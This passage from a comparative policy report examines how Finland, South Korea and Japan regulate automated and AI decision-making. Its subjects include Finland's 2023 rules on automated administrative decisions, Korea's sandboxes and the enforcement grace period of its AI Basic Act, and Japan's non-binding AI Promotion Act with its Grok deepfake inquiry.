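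The Justice Ministry's *Arviomuistio hallinnon automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvistä yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeista* (Vainio, Tarkka and Jaatinen, 2020) then proposed automating only decisions that follow mechanically from the law and clear facts, under rules set in advance. The government's bill, *HE 145/2022 vp* (Hallitus, 2022), took a similar approach. The Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of the government's actions, told parliament that the bill was necessary to give unregulated automation a legal basis (Valtioneuvoston oikeuskansleri, 2022). Parliament passed the bill on 23 February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May.

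The committee's veto explains much of this sequence. Ministries wanted permission to automate, and both Justice Ministry papers addressed the objections blocking it. But the committee could only withhold new permissions, so agencies kept using their existing automation during the four years it took to produce a general law.

### What an agency must do

The table sets the main constitutional concerns beside the matching provisions in the package that parliament approved, Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*.

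| Concern | Requirement since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Public power must rest on law | Software may decide only matters that need no case-by-case judgement, or in which an official has already made that judgement |
| Legal protection | A person can ask for a free reconsideration, which software may not decide; the decision must state that it was automated |
| Equality | The agency must document how its rules avoid discrimination |
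| Openness | The agency must publish its decision to introduce the automation, with reasons, on its website |
| Official liability | The agency must name the people responsible for quality before and after launch, and record who approved the rules as lawful |

The final dispute was over whom to prosecute. Criminal liability moved from the official who signs a decision to the people who approve, test and monitor the system. Public employees who are not civil servants carry the same criminal liability for these tasks, except that a court cannot remove them from office. The agency must also be able to show, for at least five years, which rules were used to decide each case and where a human took part.

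Software must follow "processing rules", which the law defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. The text does not mention AI, but this definition excludes machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from data. An official can write the program that trains such a model without writing, or even knowing, the rule it will use to reject an application. The Justice Ministry (Oikeusministeriö) reads the law the same way in *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025), explaining that an AI system that works more or less autonomously cannot decide a case.

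### One benefit, four applications

Suppose an agency pays parents a fixed monthly allowance for children under 17 who live in Finland. Its staff write rules that check the child's age and address and the applicant's custody in official registers. Someone verifies that the rules are lawful, then signs and dates them, and the agency publishes its decision to introduce the system.

1. A mother applies for her three-year-old, and the registers confirm everything. The software grants the allowance. Because she got all she asked for and nobody else has a stake in the case, the law does not require a right to reconsideration.
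2. The software refuses a father because the register lists his daughter as living abroad. The letter must tell him that the decision was automated and where to read about the system. He can ask for a reconsideration free of charge, and a member of staff has to look at his evidence that the register is out of date.
3. Two separated parents each claim that their son lives with them. An official must weigh the evidence. Once the official has recorded a finding, the software can complete the case and issue the decision.
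4. The agency trains a model on past fraud cases to pick out applications for closer checks. The model cannot refuse anyone. But the 2023 conditions apply to the decision that closes a case, so they don't cover the choice of whom to investigate.

The fourth case is a serious limit, because the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's biased fraud detection system caused its harm at that stage. In Finland, data protection and equality law still apply to such a model, but the rules on documentation, publication and named staff do not.

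Amnesty (2023) raised a related problem in its comments on the draft law. A decision falls outside the rules if a person checks and approves it. The draft made clear that merely formal approval would not count, but did not define it. An official who accepts hundreds of automated suggestions a day may be giving only formal approval. Amnesty concluded that the draft left agencies too much discretion over what to automate.

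### Early exceptions for tax

Agencies that already used automation had 18 months, until the start of November 2024, to document their rules and adopt a formal decision to continue using it. During that time they could also keep deciding requests for reconsideration automatically.

The Tax Administration wanted to keep reconsidering decisions automatically for longer. While parliament was still considering the general law, the government proposed exceptions for tax and customs. According to Perustuslakivaliokunta, the Constitutional Law Committee, which also reviewed this bill, the exceptions would preserve the agency's existing automated reconsideration and extend it to some new situations. One exception covered taxpayers who supply new information and get what they ask for, where a human reader would add little. Others let software issue a supplementary decision, or annul a decision so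 that the agency could process the case again. Sakslin (2022) doubted that the exceptions protected people's rights well enough.

Her doubt is reasonable for cases not decided in the taxpayer's favour. The same machine that made a mistake may handle the complaint about it, using the same data.

### Pressure to admit AI

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government, which took office in June 2023, promised in its programme to allow automated official decisions made with AI. In December 2025 the Justice Ministry began studying the legal conditions. An interim report is due by the end of 2026, and the study runs until the end of 2027, after the next parliamentary election. The ministry will decide whether to draft a law only after the study ends.

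According to the ministry's decision to set up the study, an earlier Finance Ministry project on obstacles to digitalisation had found that AI decisions might require new legislation, but agencies had not widely reported concrete needs for such decisions. If the conditions of 2023 were blocking many useful projects, agencies would probably have mentioned it, since the project was looking for obstacles. But they may also have seen no point in planning something illegal.

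The employers' federation EK is less patient, and in October 2026 it asked for a change to the constitution's rule on official liability so that managers and organisations would share more of the responsibility. Juho Mäki-Lohiluoma, who heads its work on company law, argued that the present rules restrict AI needlessly. According to Demokraatti's *EK* (2026), an article in a Social Democratic magazine, the complaint covers even routine decisions programmed in advance. That description of the law is out of date, because agencies have been able to automate such decisions since 2023 and liability already falls on the people who run the system.

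EK's proposal to hold the organisation responsible would matter for systems that learn from data. If nobody wrote the rule that produced an unlawful refusal, it may be impossible to show that any one official was at fault. The proposal would make compensation possible in such cases, but it would weaken officials' personal incentive to check the system before using it. The Constitutional Law Committee has shown no sign of giving up officials' personal liability. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 53/2025 vp* (Perustuslakivaliokunta, 2025), it criticised another bill involving AI for ignoring this liability, and insisted that it must work in practice as a system of sanctions.

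The case for loosening the rules also rests on savings, but the evidence for these is disputed. EK expects less bureaucracy and higher productivity. Finér (2026) presents research in *Raportti* under the headline that AI and automated decisions are no shortcut to savings in public administration. The Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, a think tank linked to the Social Democrats, published *Raportti*.

### Advice before decisions

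The government has moved faster on official advice. The 2023 package allowed chatbots only if the agency had checked the content of their answers beforehand, which ruled out language models that write a new answer each time. Legislators excluded these models deliberately because they could not yet settle who would be liable for AI's answers and wanted to see the EU's rules first.

With the AI Act in place, the government returned to the question in 2026 with a bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Hallitus, 2026). Agencies would no longer have to approve every answer, but they would have to ensure that the service as a whole is lawful before launch, monitor it in use, assess its effects on users' rights and on equality, and keep human advice available. The government wants the bill to take effect on 1 January 2027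 or soon after. The Constitutional Law Committee had asked ministers to hurry because it considered legislation on AI advice necessary.

This relaxes a real safeguard. Someone who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date may lose money, and under the present rules a person would have checked that date. But the officials who worked on the proposal expected AI to help maintain the service as staff numbers fall, so without it some callers may face a long wait.

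In September 2026 the government also proposed letting a medical device, possibly using AI, assess how urgently patients need care. Patients could choose a health professional instead, the device would have to refer urgent or unclear cases to one, and professionals would still decide on treatment (Demokraatti's *Tekoäly valtaa terveydenhoitoa*, 2026). In July the government had decided to amend a parallel bill on technology in social care because of the committee's opinion (Valtioneuvosto's *Hallitus täydentää esitystä teknologian hyödyntämisestä sosiaalihuollon palveluissa*, 2026).

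### How the law fits with the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Most of the software that Finland permits to decide cases therefore falls outside the Act. Finland bars most of the systems that the Act does cover from deciding cases, but they can still help officials, and those used in fields such as benefits and immigration may count as high-risk.

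In its 2026 bill, the Finnish government chose to keep Finland's own conditions rather than rely on the AI Act alone. It pointed out that the Act's high-risk uses do not include taxation, customs, population records or business permits, whereas the constitution applies to all of them. Even where the Act applies, the government considered the Act's duties too general to secure good administration and official liability. This argument would have been harder to win in Sweden, which has a presumption against national additions.

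Finland was also quicker than its neighbours to set up enforcement. Its national act on the supervision of AI systems took effect on 1 January 2026, while Sweden was still relying on a temporary instruction eleven months later. The Finnish act designates authorities and sets penalties. The transport and communications agency, Traficom, checks that people are told when they are talking to an AI system. The act does not cover sandboxes, but the government is preparing separate legislation for them.

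### Who checks compliance

On paper, Finland does well on the first of the five tests, because its duties for automated decisions have applied to new systems since May 2023 and to older ones since November 2024, and nobody has postponed them. The duties are also stricter than before, when agencies automated decisions without specific rules.

Enforcement is weaker. The 2023 package created no supervisor, licence or fine, so there is no dedicated staff or budget to measure. Agencies approve their own systems. The ombudsman can demand information, issue reprimands and have officials prosecuted, but cannot order an agency to switch off its software. The Data Protection Ombudsman can stop unlawful processing of personal data, which covers many cases but not, for example, a badly reasoned decision about a company.

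The duty to publish should make outside checks easier, since a journalist can compare an agency's stated reasons with the law. But each agency publishes on its own website, and the law does not require a central list. There appears to be no published audit of how many agencies met the November 2024 deadline or how many automated decisions humans later overturned. Without the number of overturned decisions, it is hard to tell whether the right to reconsideration corrects mistakes or mostly goes unused.

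The law's conditions came from constitutional review and from the ombudsman's criticism of a system already in use, not from a trial. The Justice Ministry is now collecting examples from agencies for a study. These could provide practical evidence if the ministry publishes failures as well as plans.

The most direct check now under way is an inquiry into the municipality of Humppila. In September 2026 Helsingin Sanomat reported that Humppila had handed tasks of its administrative and technical directors to AI. Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, a deputy ombudsman, then opened the inquiry on her own initiative, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026). She does not suspect abuse but wants to know which tasks the municipality gives to AI and who is responsible for the results. The answers may show whether its staff still make the decisions themselves.

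## South Korea: permit first, regulate later

Finland set conditions its agencies must meet before software can decide a case, and has not yet decided whether AI may do so. South Korea's policy for new technology reverses that order. In 2019 its National Assembly wrote the principle "permit first, regulate later" into the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, the general law on how the government makes rules.

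The principle is a response to Korean statutes, which usually list what companies may do and so in effect forbid anything new, as Lee Won-woo of Seoul National University explains in *Care Robots* (Yun, 2026), an article in the newspaper Edaily. For example, a delivery robot could not use the pavement while traffic law classed it as a vehicle. Under the principle, officials writing rules for a new technology should prefer to list prohibitions and allow everything else, to define products broadly enough to include later inventions, or to wait until a product is on sale before imposing duties.

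This approach guides people who draft new rules but does not help a company whose product an existing rule blocks. For such companies, South Korea opened regulatory sandboxes in January 2019, starting with information and communications technology (ICT) and industrial products. Sandboxes for finance and regional special zones followed that spring.

### Three routes through the sandbox

A company can use the main sandboxes in three ways:

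- Quick confirmation. The company asks whether any rule applies to its product. Ministries have 30 days to answer, and in the ICT sandbox the law treats silence as meaning that no permit is necessary.
- Temporary permission. If no existing standard fits the product, the company may sell it while ministries write one.
- Exemption for testing. If a rule forbids the product or its status is unclear, the company may test it within limits on time, place and scale.

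Temporary permissions and testing exemptions originally ran for two years and could be extended for two more, according to Lee, in *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation*. In 2020 the government planned to grant temporary permission to companies whose tests had proved safe, so that they could keep operating while the law was updated (Joo, *Regulatory Sandbox Revision... 'Temporary Approval' Granted Upon Safety Verification of 'Demonstration Exemption'*). It later planned shorter reviews and longer terms from 2026 (Asia Economy, *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased*, 2025).

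The testing exemption is what British ministers want for their AI Growth Lab, and South Korea has more than seven years' experience of it.

An exemption lifts only the rules named in the company's designation. Duties on data protection, medical care, consumer rights and copyright otherwise stay in force, as patent attorney Kwon Eun-gu stresses in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (2026). The company must tell users that it is operating under an exemption and when the exemption ends. If it breaks the conditions, or the product endangers life or health, the authorities can stop the trial or cancel the designation.

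The company also remains liable for any damage and must normally have liability insurance before it starts. In the finance sandbox, a company must compensate a customer for a loss unless it can prove it was not at fault. This helps customers, who would otherwise have to prove the company was at fault even though they may not understand its product.

### People who never applied

Many AI companies apply to the sandbox because they need data. Self-driving cars and delivery robots learn from footage of real streets, which shows faces and number plates. Blurring the faces protects passers-by but may make it harder for a robot to learn which way a pedestrian is looking. Kakao Mobility, a taxi and mapping company, and Woowa Brothers, which runs a food delivery app, could use unblurred footage only after receiving exemptions.

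The Ministry of Science and ICT has approved more sensitive uses. In May 2026 it allowed an AI project for severely injured patients to record video in trauma rooms without prior consent, because many of the patients are unconscious. The project must ask for consent afterwards and remove identifying details. In July the ministry exempted a service that runs on the user's own phone and compares callers' voices with those of known phone fraudsters.

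Kwon points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers in these trials never applied to join a sandbox. Warning users, the usual safeguard, does little for them, since a pedestrian cannot opt out of passing a robot's camera. Kwon therefore wants trials to test limits on collecting, sharing and keeping data as seriously as they test the technology. That would include a plan for false alarms, such as when the service mistakes an innocent caller for a fraudster.

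### How many exemptions became law

The authorities approved 632 projects between January 2019 and January 2022, according to the government's release *3 years of regulatory sandbox implementation, publication of regulatory sandbox white paper*. The white paper, *규제샌드박스 백서* (2022), credits the sandboxes with 4.8 trillion won of investment, 150 billion won of extra sales and about 6,000 jobs over three years. It also reports company satisfaction of about 90%. But these figures have no comparison group and don't measure harm.

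Few projects had led to legal changes by April 2020. Of the 227 approved by then, ministries had fully revised the rules for 9 (4%), partly revised them for 18 (8%), and were preparing revisions for another 64. Many trials were only months old, so the share with revised rules has probably risen since.

Delivery robots are the clearest success. After several years of trials under exemptions, legislators changed the traffic and robot laws in 2023 to let robots use pavements. The changes also require operators to insure their robots and have them certified as safe. Supporters of sandboxes hope for reforms like this, which remove a barrier and add protections at the same time.

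In the second example, the National Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act on 20 August 2026 so that AI developers can use lawfully collected personal data in its original form, as the robot companies had done under exemptions. Developers must show that coded or anonymous data would not be enough and that the project serves a public need. They also need stronger safeguards and approval from the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator. The commission's approval of each use keeps some of the supervision that the sandbox provided. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation.

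### Exemptions that never end

Critics of "permit first, regulate later" mostly complain that the permanent rules come too slowly. Ministries do not have to change the law before a testing exemption expires, so a company's product can become illegal again even after a successful trial. Lucent Block, a platform for buying shares in buildings, entered the finance sandbox in 2021 and had to extend its exemption because permanent rules were late. Home-sharing, a business more than ten years old, still depends on exemptions.

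Renewing an exemption can be safer than passing a hasty permanent law, because the conditions and supervision continue. But it also lets ministries keep setting the terms for a few chosen companies without a debate in parliament. Yun also reports that the sandbox keeps admitting projects similar to earlier ones. These repeat trials produce little new evidence and work more like licences.

Entering a sandbox can also be slow. Applicants to the ICT sandbox must receive a decision within 30 days, but that limit doesn't include the consultations that come first. By September 2026, one start-up that makes AI care robots had spent four months in these consultations while ministries discussed whether its robot was a medical device or a welfare aid. Six ministries run eight sandboxes, and some companies don't know which one to approach.

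Applications to the ICT sandbox fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, and to 33 in the first seven months of 2026. Designations fell from 51 to 45, then to 8 by July. Yet demand from AI companies grew, and AI accounted for 11 of 12 new projects by July. In finance, securities firms received 13 designations between January and September 2026, 80% fewer than a year earlier (Noh, 2026, *증권가 혁신 실험 뜸해졌다···샌드박스 지정 1년 새 80% 급감*). Noh attributes this partly to delayed laws on digital assets, and reports a growing belief that a successful trial rarely leads to permanent permission.

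In 2025 the government issued common guidelines for all the sandboxes because trials had suffered from excessive conditions, unclear measures of success and late changes to the law. *ICT 규제샌드박스 규제 신속 확인 서비스 개시* (An, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the science ministry began offering 300 companies an AI tool that looks up which rules apply to a product and which permits it needs. That month Prime Minister Han Seong-sook promised a single support centre and a requirement to revise the law.

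Requiring ministries to revise the law would help companies, but it could lead ministries to base general rules on trials too small to reveal rarer harms. It would be safer to require ministries to decide by a deadline whether to change the rule or end the exemption, and to publish their reasons. Kwon makes a similar proposal, asking regulators to publish failures and the reasons for stopping trials as well as successes.

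On 23 October, President Lee Jae-myung said that the jobs, start-ups and investments created by changing rules mattered as well as the number of rules changed. He also said that the state should keep strengthening rules that protect life and safety, according to Moon (2026), in *李 "규제 개선 중요하지만, 투자·창업·일자리 만들어냈는지도 중요*. A pending bill on regional special zones contains about 300 exemptions, the most in any single Korean law.

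### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 with support from both main parties, combines promotion and regulation. It took effect on 22 January 2026. The amended text has 17 articles in its chapter on developing the industry, covering subjects such as training data, data centres and help for small firms, and 10 in its chapter on ethics and trust (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Amendments added three of the 17 articles on industry and none of the 10 on ethics and trust.

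Some of the articles on trust only encourage good practice, for example by letting companies set up ethics committees. The binding duties apply to companies that develop AI or sell products and services built on it, including foreign companies that serve Korean users. People and organisations that only use AI have no duties under the Act.

| Type of AI | Main duties | Sanction for a first breach |
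|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI, used in one of ten listed areas and able to affect life, safety or basic rights significantly | Tell users in advance; manage risks; explain results; supervise the system; protect users; keep records for five years | A fine for not telling users; an order to correct other breaches |
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance; label output, clearly so for deepfakes | A fine for not telling users; an order to correct missing labels |
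| The largest advanced models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; set up a risk management system; report the results to the ministry | An order to correct the breach |

The ten areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear power, hiring and lending, transport, and school assessment, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company must work out for itself whether its product is high-impact, but can ask the ministry to confirm. The ministry normally has 30 days to answer and can take another 30.

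The Act requires companies only to make an effort to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights. It encourages these assessments by requiring public bodies to give priority to products that have had one.

South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ refers to the total number of calculations used to train a model. Some English accounts mistakenly give it as calculations per second, which is a measure of computer speed. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is ten times lower, at 10²⁵, while California's law on frontier models also uses 10²⁶.

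### How the decree narrowed the Act

The Act leaves many details to a government enforcement decree. The ministry described its approach as the minimum necessary regulation, and the decree limited several duties to fewer systems or companies.

The most important change concerns human involvement. AI in a listed area does not count as high-impact if a person takes part in the final decision, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants and an employee confirms each result. Under the EU AI Act, the scoring system would still be high-risk, and its maker would have to provide for human oversight. In South Korea, the employee's involvement can exempt the system from the high-impact category and therefore from the duties to explain results and manage risks.

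The exclusion relies on people to catch the machine's mistakes, but the British trials of medical AI gave reasons to doubt that they do. Finland at least tried to rule out purely formal approval.

The decree also narrows the duty on the largest models. The duty applies only to models that reach 10²⁶ operations, use cutting-edge technology, and pose a risk that could broadly and significantly affect people's basic rights.

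Two more provisions avoid duplication. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a company as complying if it already takes similar measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products. This is reasonable if the other law is as strict. The draft also treats a company that offers an AI service as complying if the original developer has complied. This is harder to defend, because a developer can test a general model for common errors but cannot foresee all the risks of another company using it to rank patients in an emergency department.

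Some critics still think the Act reaches too far. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, criticises the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". It recommends that the Act cover only systems that create genuinely new problems. The combined tests for large models partly address this criticism, since coverage no longer depends on a training figure alone.

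### What the grace period suspends

Published accounts of the grace period conflict, mainly because the policy changed between autumn 2025 and January 2026. The law firm Cooley mentions only a pause on fines, while others say that investigations are on hold too.

Industry had asked for a long pause. A speaker at a parliamentary hearing in February 2025 wanted two or three years, according to the headline of Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. In September the government refused to suspend the duties but offered a grace period for fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). On 29 October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that he was considering a grace period for investigations too. Hwang Jeong-a, a lawmaker, asked for start-ups to get three years' grace from both fines and investigations (Asia Economy, *Considering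 Grace Period for AI Basic Act Fact-Finding Authority*). The ministry's 12 November release still mentioned a grace period only for fines.

On 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for both investigations and fines, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). During that period, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, violations of human rights or damage to the country. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Shin & Kim that refers to the ministry's releases, counts corrective orders as part of the suspension. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also describes investigations and fines as generally deferred.

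Without inspections, the ministry depends on what companies choose to tell it. It runs a help desk where they can ask about the rules, even anonymously, and plans to improve its guidelines as questions come in. But companies that do not notice or do not care that they are breaking the law have no reason to use the help desk.

For most companies, the arrangement is therefore almost the same as a delay, although the ministry can act at once after a serious accident. If a hospital uses a high-impact system without proper supervision, the ministry will not normally investigate until somebody has been seriously harmed.

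The EU would need another law to move its dates again, but the Korean ministry could extend its grace period without a vote in parliament, because it announced the period itself and promised "at least" a year. The grace period can end no earlier than 22 January 2027.

### What the maximum fine is worth

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $21,000. It applies directly to three breaches: failing to tell users that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a local representative when required, and failing to obey a corrective order.

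A foreign company without a Korean office needs a local representative if its total revenue was at least one trillion won in the previous year. For a company exactly at that level, the maximum fine is

30,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.00003, or 0.003% of annual revenue.

A company with annual turnover of 1 trillion won takes in 30 million won, the maximum fine for one breach, in about 16 minutes. The maximum for all three breaches would be 90 million won, or 0.009% of its turnover. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the South Korean maximum for one breach.

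The fine would be a greater burden for smaller companies. A foreign company also needs a representative if its AI services earned 10 billion won in a year, or if it averaged a million Korean users a day over three months. For a company with 10 billion won in annual revenue, the 30 million won fine is 0.3% of that revenue, or about one day's worth.

The ministry can order a company to suspend a service, which could cost the company far more than a fine. But the maximum fine for disobeying the order is the same 30 million won. A company that earns more than that from the service each day might find it cheaper to ignore the order, if it did not mind the damage to its reputation or its chances of winning public contracts.

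If the developer of one of the largest models does not manage its risks or report to the ministry, the ministry must first investigate and then order a correction. It can fine the developer only for disobeying that order. The ministry has paused these investigations during the grace period, so it normally cannot order corrections or impose fines either.

### Is it a moratorium?

Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argues that the decree and grace period make the Act's regulatory side largely symbolic. Min quotes ministry documents according to which the grace period for fines should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Yoo (2025), in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*, reports that the ministry told the new president's planning team in June 2025 that suspending fines would work much like delaying the provision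 on fines.

When Min was writing in the autumn of 2025, the government planned to withhold only fines. It has since extended the grace period to investigations, which makes Min's charge stronger. Min's argument that the thresholds for a local representative spare all but the largest technology companies is less convincing, because a medium-sized AI company could easily reach 10 billion won (less than $7 million) of AI revenue.

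Korean officials answer that the Act is the first in the world to impose binding safety duties on frontier AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). They are wrong, because the EU's duties on the most capable models began in August 2025 and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's. The Act is still among the first such laws. Britain has no equivalent, although its government has far more expertise on frontier models, and Japan's AI law has no penalties.

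Officials can also point out that developers can already see from the Act what to prepare, and that the ministry could begin enforcing it without waiting for new legislation. The Act gives the country's AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, which the British institute lacks. The training threshold will cover more models if developers keep using more computing power.

Both sides are partly right, because one describes the text of the law and the other its enforcement. In 2026 the duties on frontier models were binding, but a developer that ignored them risked almost nothing unless its model caused a disaster. Whether the Act is a moratorium depends on what the ministry does when the minimum year ends. There is some reason to doubt that it will fully enforce the duties then, since Kim Kyung-man, its director general for AI policy, told reporters in January that the Act "is not regulation"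 but a benchmark.

Min expects data protection law to provide the real oversight, and there is good evidence for this. In 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab, a small start-up that had trained its chatbot on people's private messages, 103 million won, more than three times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. But the August 2026 amendment on personal data for AI relaxes this law, under the commission's supervision. Data protection law also does little to address a model that helps somebody attack a power station.

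### Changes since January 2026

Most of the amendments adopted so far promote AI. One package passed on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, and its remaining parts came into force on 21 July 2026. The package requires public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and sets up a way to confirm which products qualify, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

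The same package protects "AI-vulnerable groups", which Korean law defines as people who have trouble using AI. The draft decree listed job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region, among others. The state must give these groups a say in policy and support their access to AI. These measures are useful, but they do not protect someone whom a hiring system rejects unfairly.

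Six months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure how to tell whether a product was high-impact, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* also found numerous implementation problems after nearly 13 months of preparation. These findings weaken the argument that extra time alone will make duties clear. Investigations would force the ministry to decide hard cases, and other companies could learn from its published decisions which products count as high-impact.

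Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, as An reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). By 7 August, seven had gone to the science and technology committee. Some bills would ease the rules, for example by dropping the labelling duty when AI has only corrected colours or filled in a background. Others would tighten them by making companies limit what AI agents may do, or by extending the high-impact category to systems that assign work to employees.

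A bill from ten lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party goes furthest on frontier models. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current Act has no adequate system for such models, although officials had presented the Act's safety duties as a world first seven months earlier.

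## Japan: a promotion law without penalties

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the law usually called the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law imposed hardly any duties on companies, whereas South Korea wrote duties into its AI law and then suspended most of the enforcement. In November 2026 the Japanese government outlined an amendment that would add duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

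### A law to get Japan using AI

The Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy, gives two reasons for the Act in its slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026). Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the technology. The slides cite a government survey in which 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI by 2024, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China.

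Japanese people who did not use generative AI most often said that they did not need it (40.4%) or did not know how to use it (38.6%), so legal obstacles do not explain that gap. Companies may have had other reasons, but the Act does not relax any rules for them either. It promotes AI through planning and spending.

The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every cabinet minister. On 19 December 2025 the headquarters issued guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. Under these voluntary guidelines, companies should manage risks throughout a system's life, be open with the people it affects and make it adequately safe. Four days later the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which the government intends to revise at least once a year.

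Japan's draft AI budget for fiscal year 2026 allocates 455.9 billion of its 502.7 billion yen to developing AI and 1.1 billion, about 0.2%, to AI governance, according to the law firm White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. Japan spends more than that on oversight, because regulators such as the data protection authority have their own budgets.

Article 7 of the Act tells companies to try to use AI to become more efficient, and to cooperate with the government's AI measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the duty to cooperate as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", whereas the Cabinet Office's summary states that companies must cooperate. The Act sets no penalty in either case.

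The Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito, which then governed without a lower-house majority, passed the Act with support from the Constitutional Democrats, the largest opposition party. One worry in the Diet was that the bill did too little about sexual images. The day before the final vote, Toshiko Takeya of Komeito asked whether the bill contained measures to prevent people from using generative AI to make child abuse material or intimate images of real people.

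The minister, Minoru Kiuchi, replied that existing criminal law would come first. Where that was difficult to apply and people's rights were at risk, the government would investigate under Article 16 of the bill and then offer guidance and advice. *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a page on a site that indexes Diet debates, points out that his answer set no deadline for removing images or helping victims. The answer also did not explain when an investigation would lead to a new law.

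Japan already had a regulatory sandbox, opened in 2018, for new technology in any sector. Companies used it to run limited trials of products that existing rules had not anticipated. In 2019, for example, two firms tested electric scooters on university campuses. Trials on public roads followed under a separate scheme, and the Diet later changed the traffic law to let people aged 16 and over ride certain scooters without a licence. The AI Promotion Act relies on guidelines and government inquiries instead.

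### What the state can do after a harm

Suppose that a company's AI product harms people in Japan. Under the Act and existing law, the response would go roughly as follows:

1. The police, the courts and sector regulators apply any law that already covers the harm.
2. If those laws do not fit, the government can use Article 16 to gather information and analyse the case. It can ask the company questions, but the company faces no penalty for ignoring them.
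3. The government can give the company guidance or advice, which the company may also ignore.
4. The government can publish what it has found. The legal guide Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says this may include the company's name. Article 16 itself mentions only guidance, advice, providing information and "other necessary measures", so the power to name a company depends on how officials read those words.

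If the company still refuses to change, the state has to use existing law or pass a new one. Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Civil Code, the Product Liability Act and the Penal Code as the general laws that apply to AI. Data protection and copyright law also apply.

These laws can lead to arrests. In August 2026 police arrested a man on suspicion of using generative AI to turn photographs of a 12-year-old girl into nude images and of sharing them in an online community of more than 1,000 people, according to Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images*. It is legally harder to hold the maker of an AI tool responsible than the person who used it, and the government needs Article 16 mainly for such cases.

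Members of a government working group raised two further limits of Article 16 in October 2026. First, its text covers cases where rights have already been infringed, so officials may not be able to use it to demand a report when harm is only likely, although Kiuchi had told the Diet that it would cover cases where rights were at risk. Second, Japan's sector laws mostly govern the use of AI, which leaves few rules for a model that a company is still developing or testing.

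### The Grok inquiry

The law's first well-known test came in January 2026, when users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. X has tens of millions of users in Japan.

On Friday 16 January, the Japanese government said the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards and to report how it planned to deal with the problem. It had also sent X written questions, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). The government had not yet issued formal guidance under the AI law but said it might if nothing improved, according to the news agency Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

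X had not replied by then. Kaneko (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, that Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government would examine every option, "including legal measures", if the situation did not improve. Onoda was in effect threatening X with stronger measures than the Act provides.

xAI, which develops Grok, had already acted two days earlier. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped all users on X from using Grok to edit images of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It had introduced narrower limits the week before.

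Pressure abroad explains these changes better than Japanese advice does. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, BBC). The Japanese government did not say when it first wrote to the company, so it may have sent its request before 14 January. But a company that was changing Grok in response would probably have answered the request.

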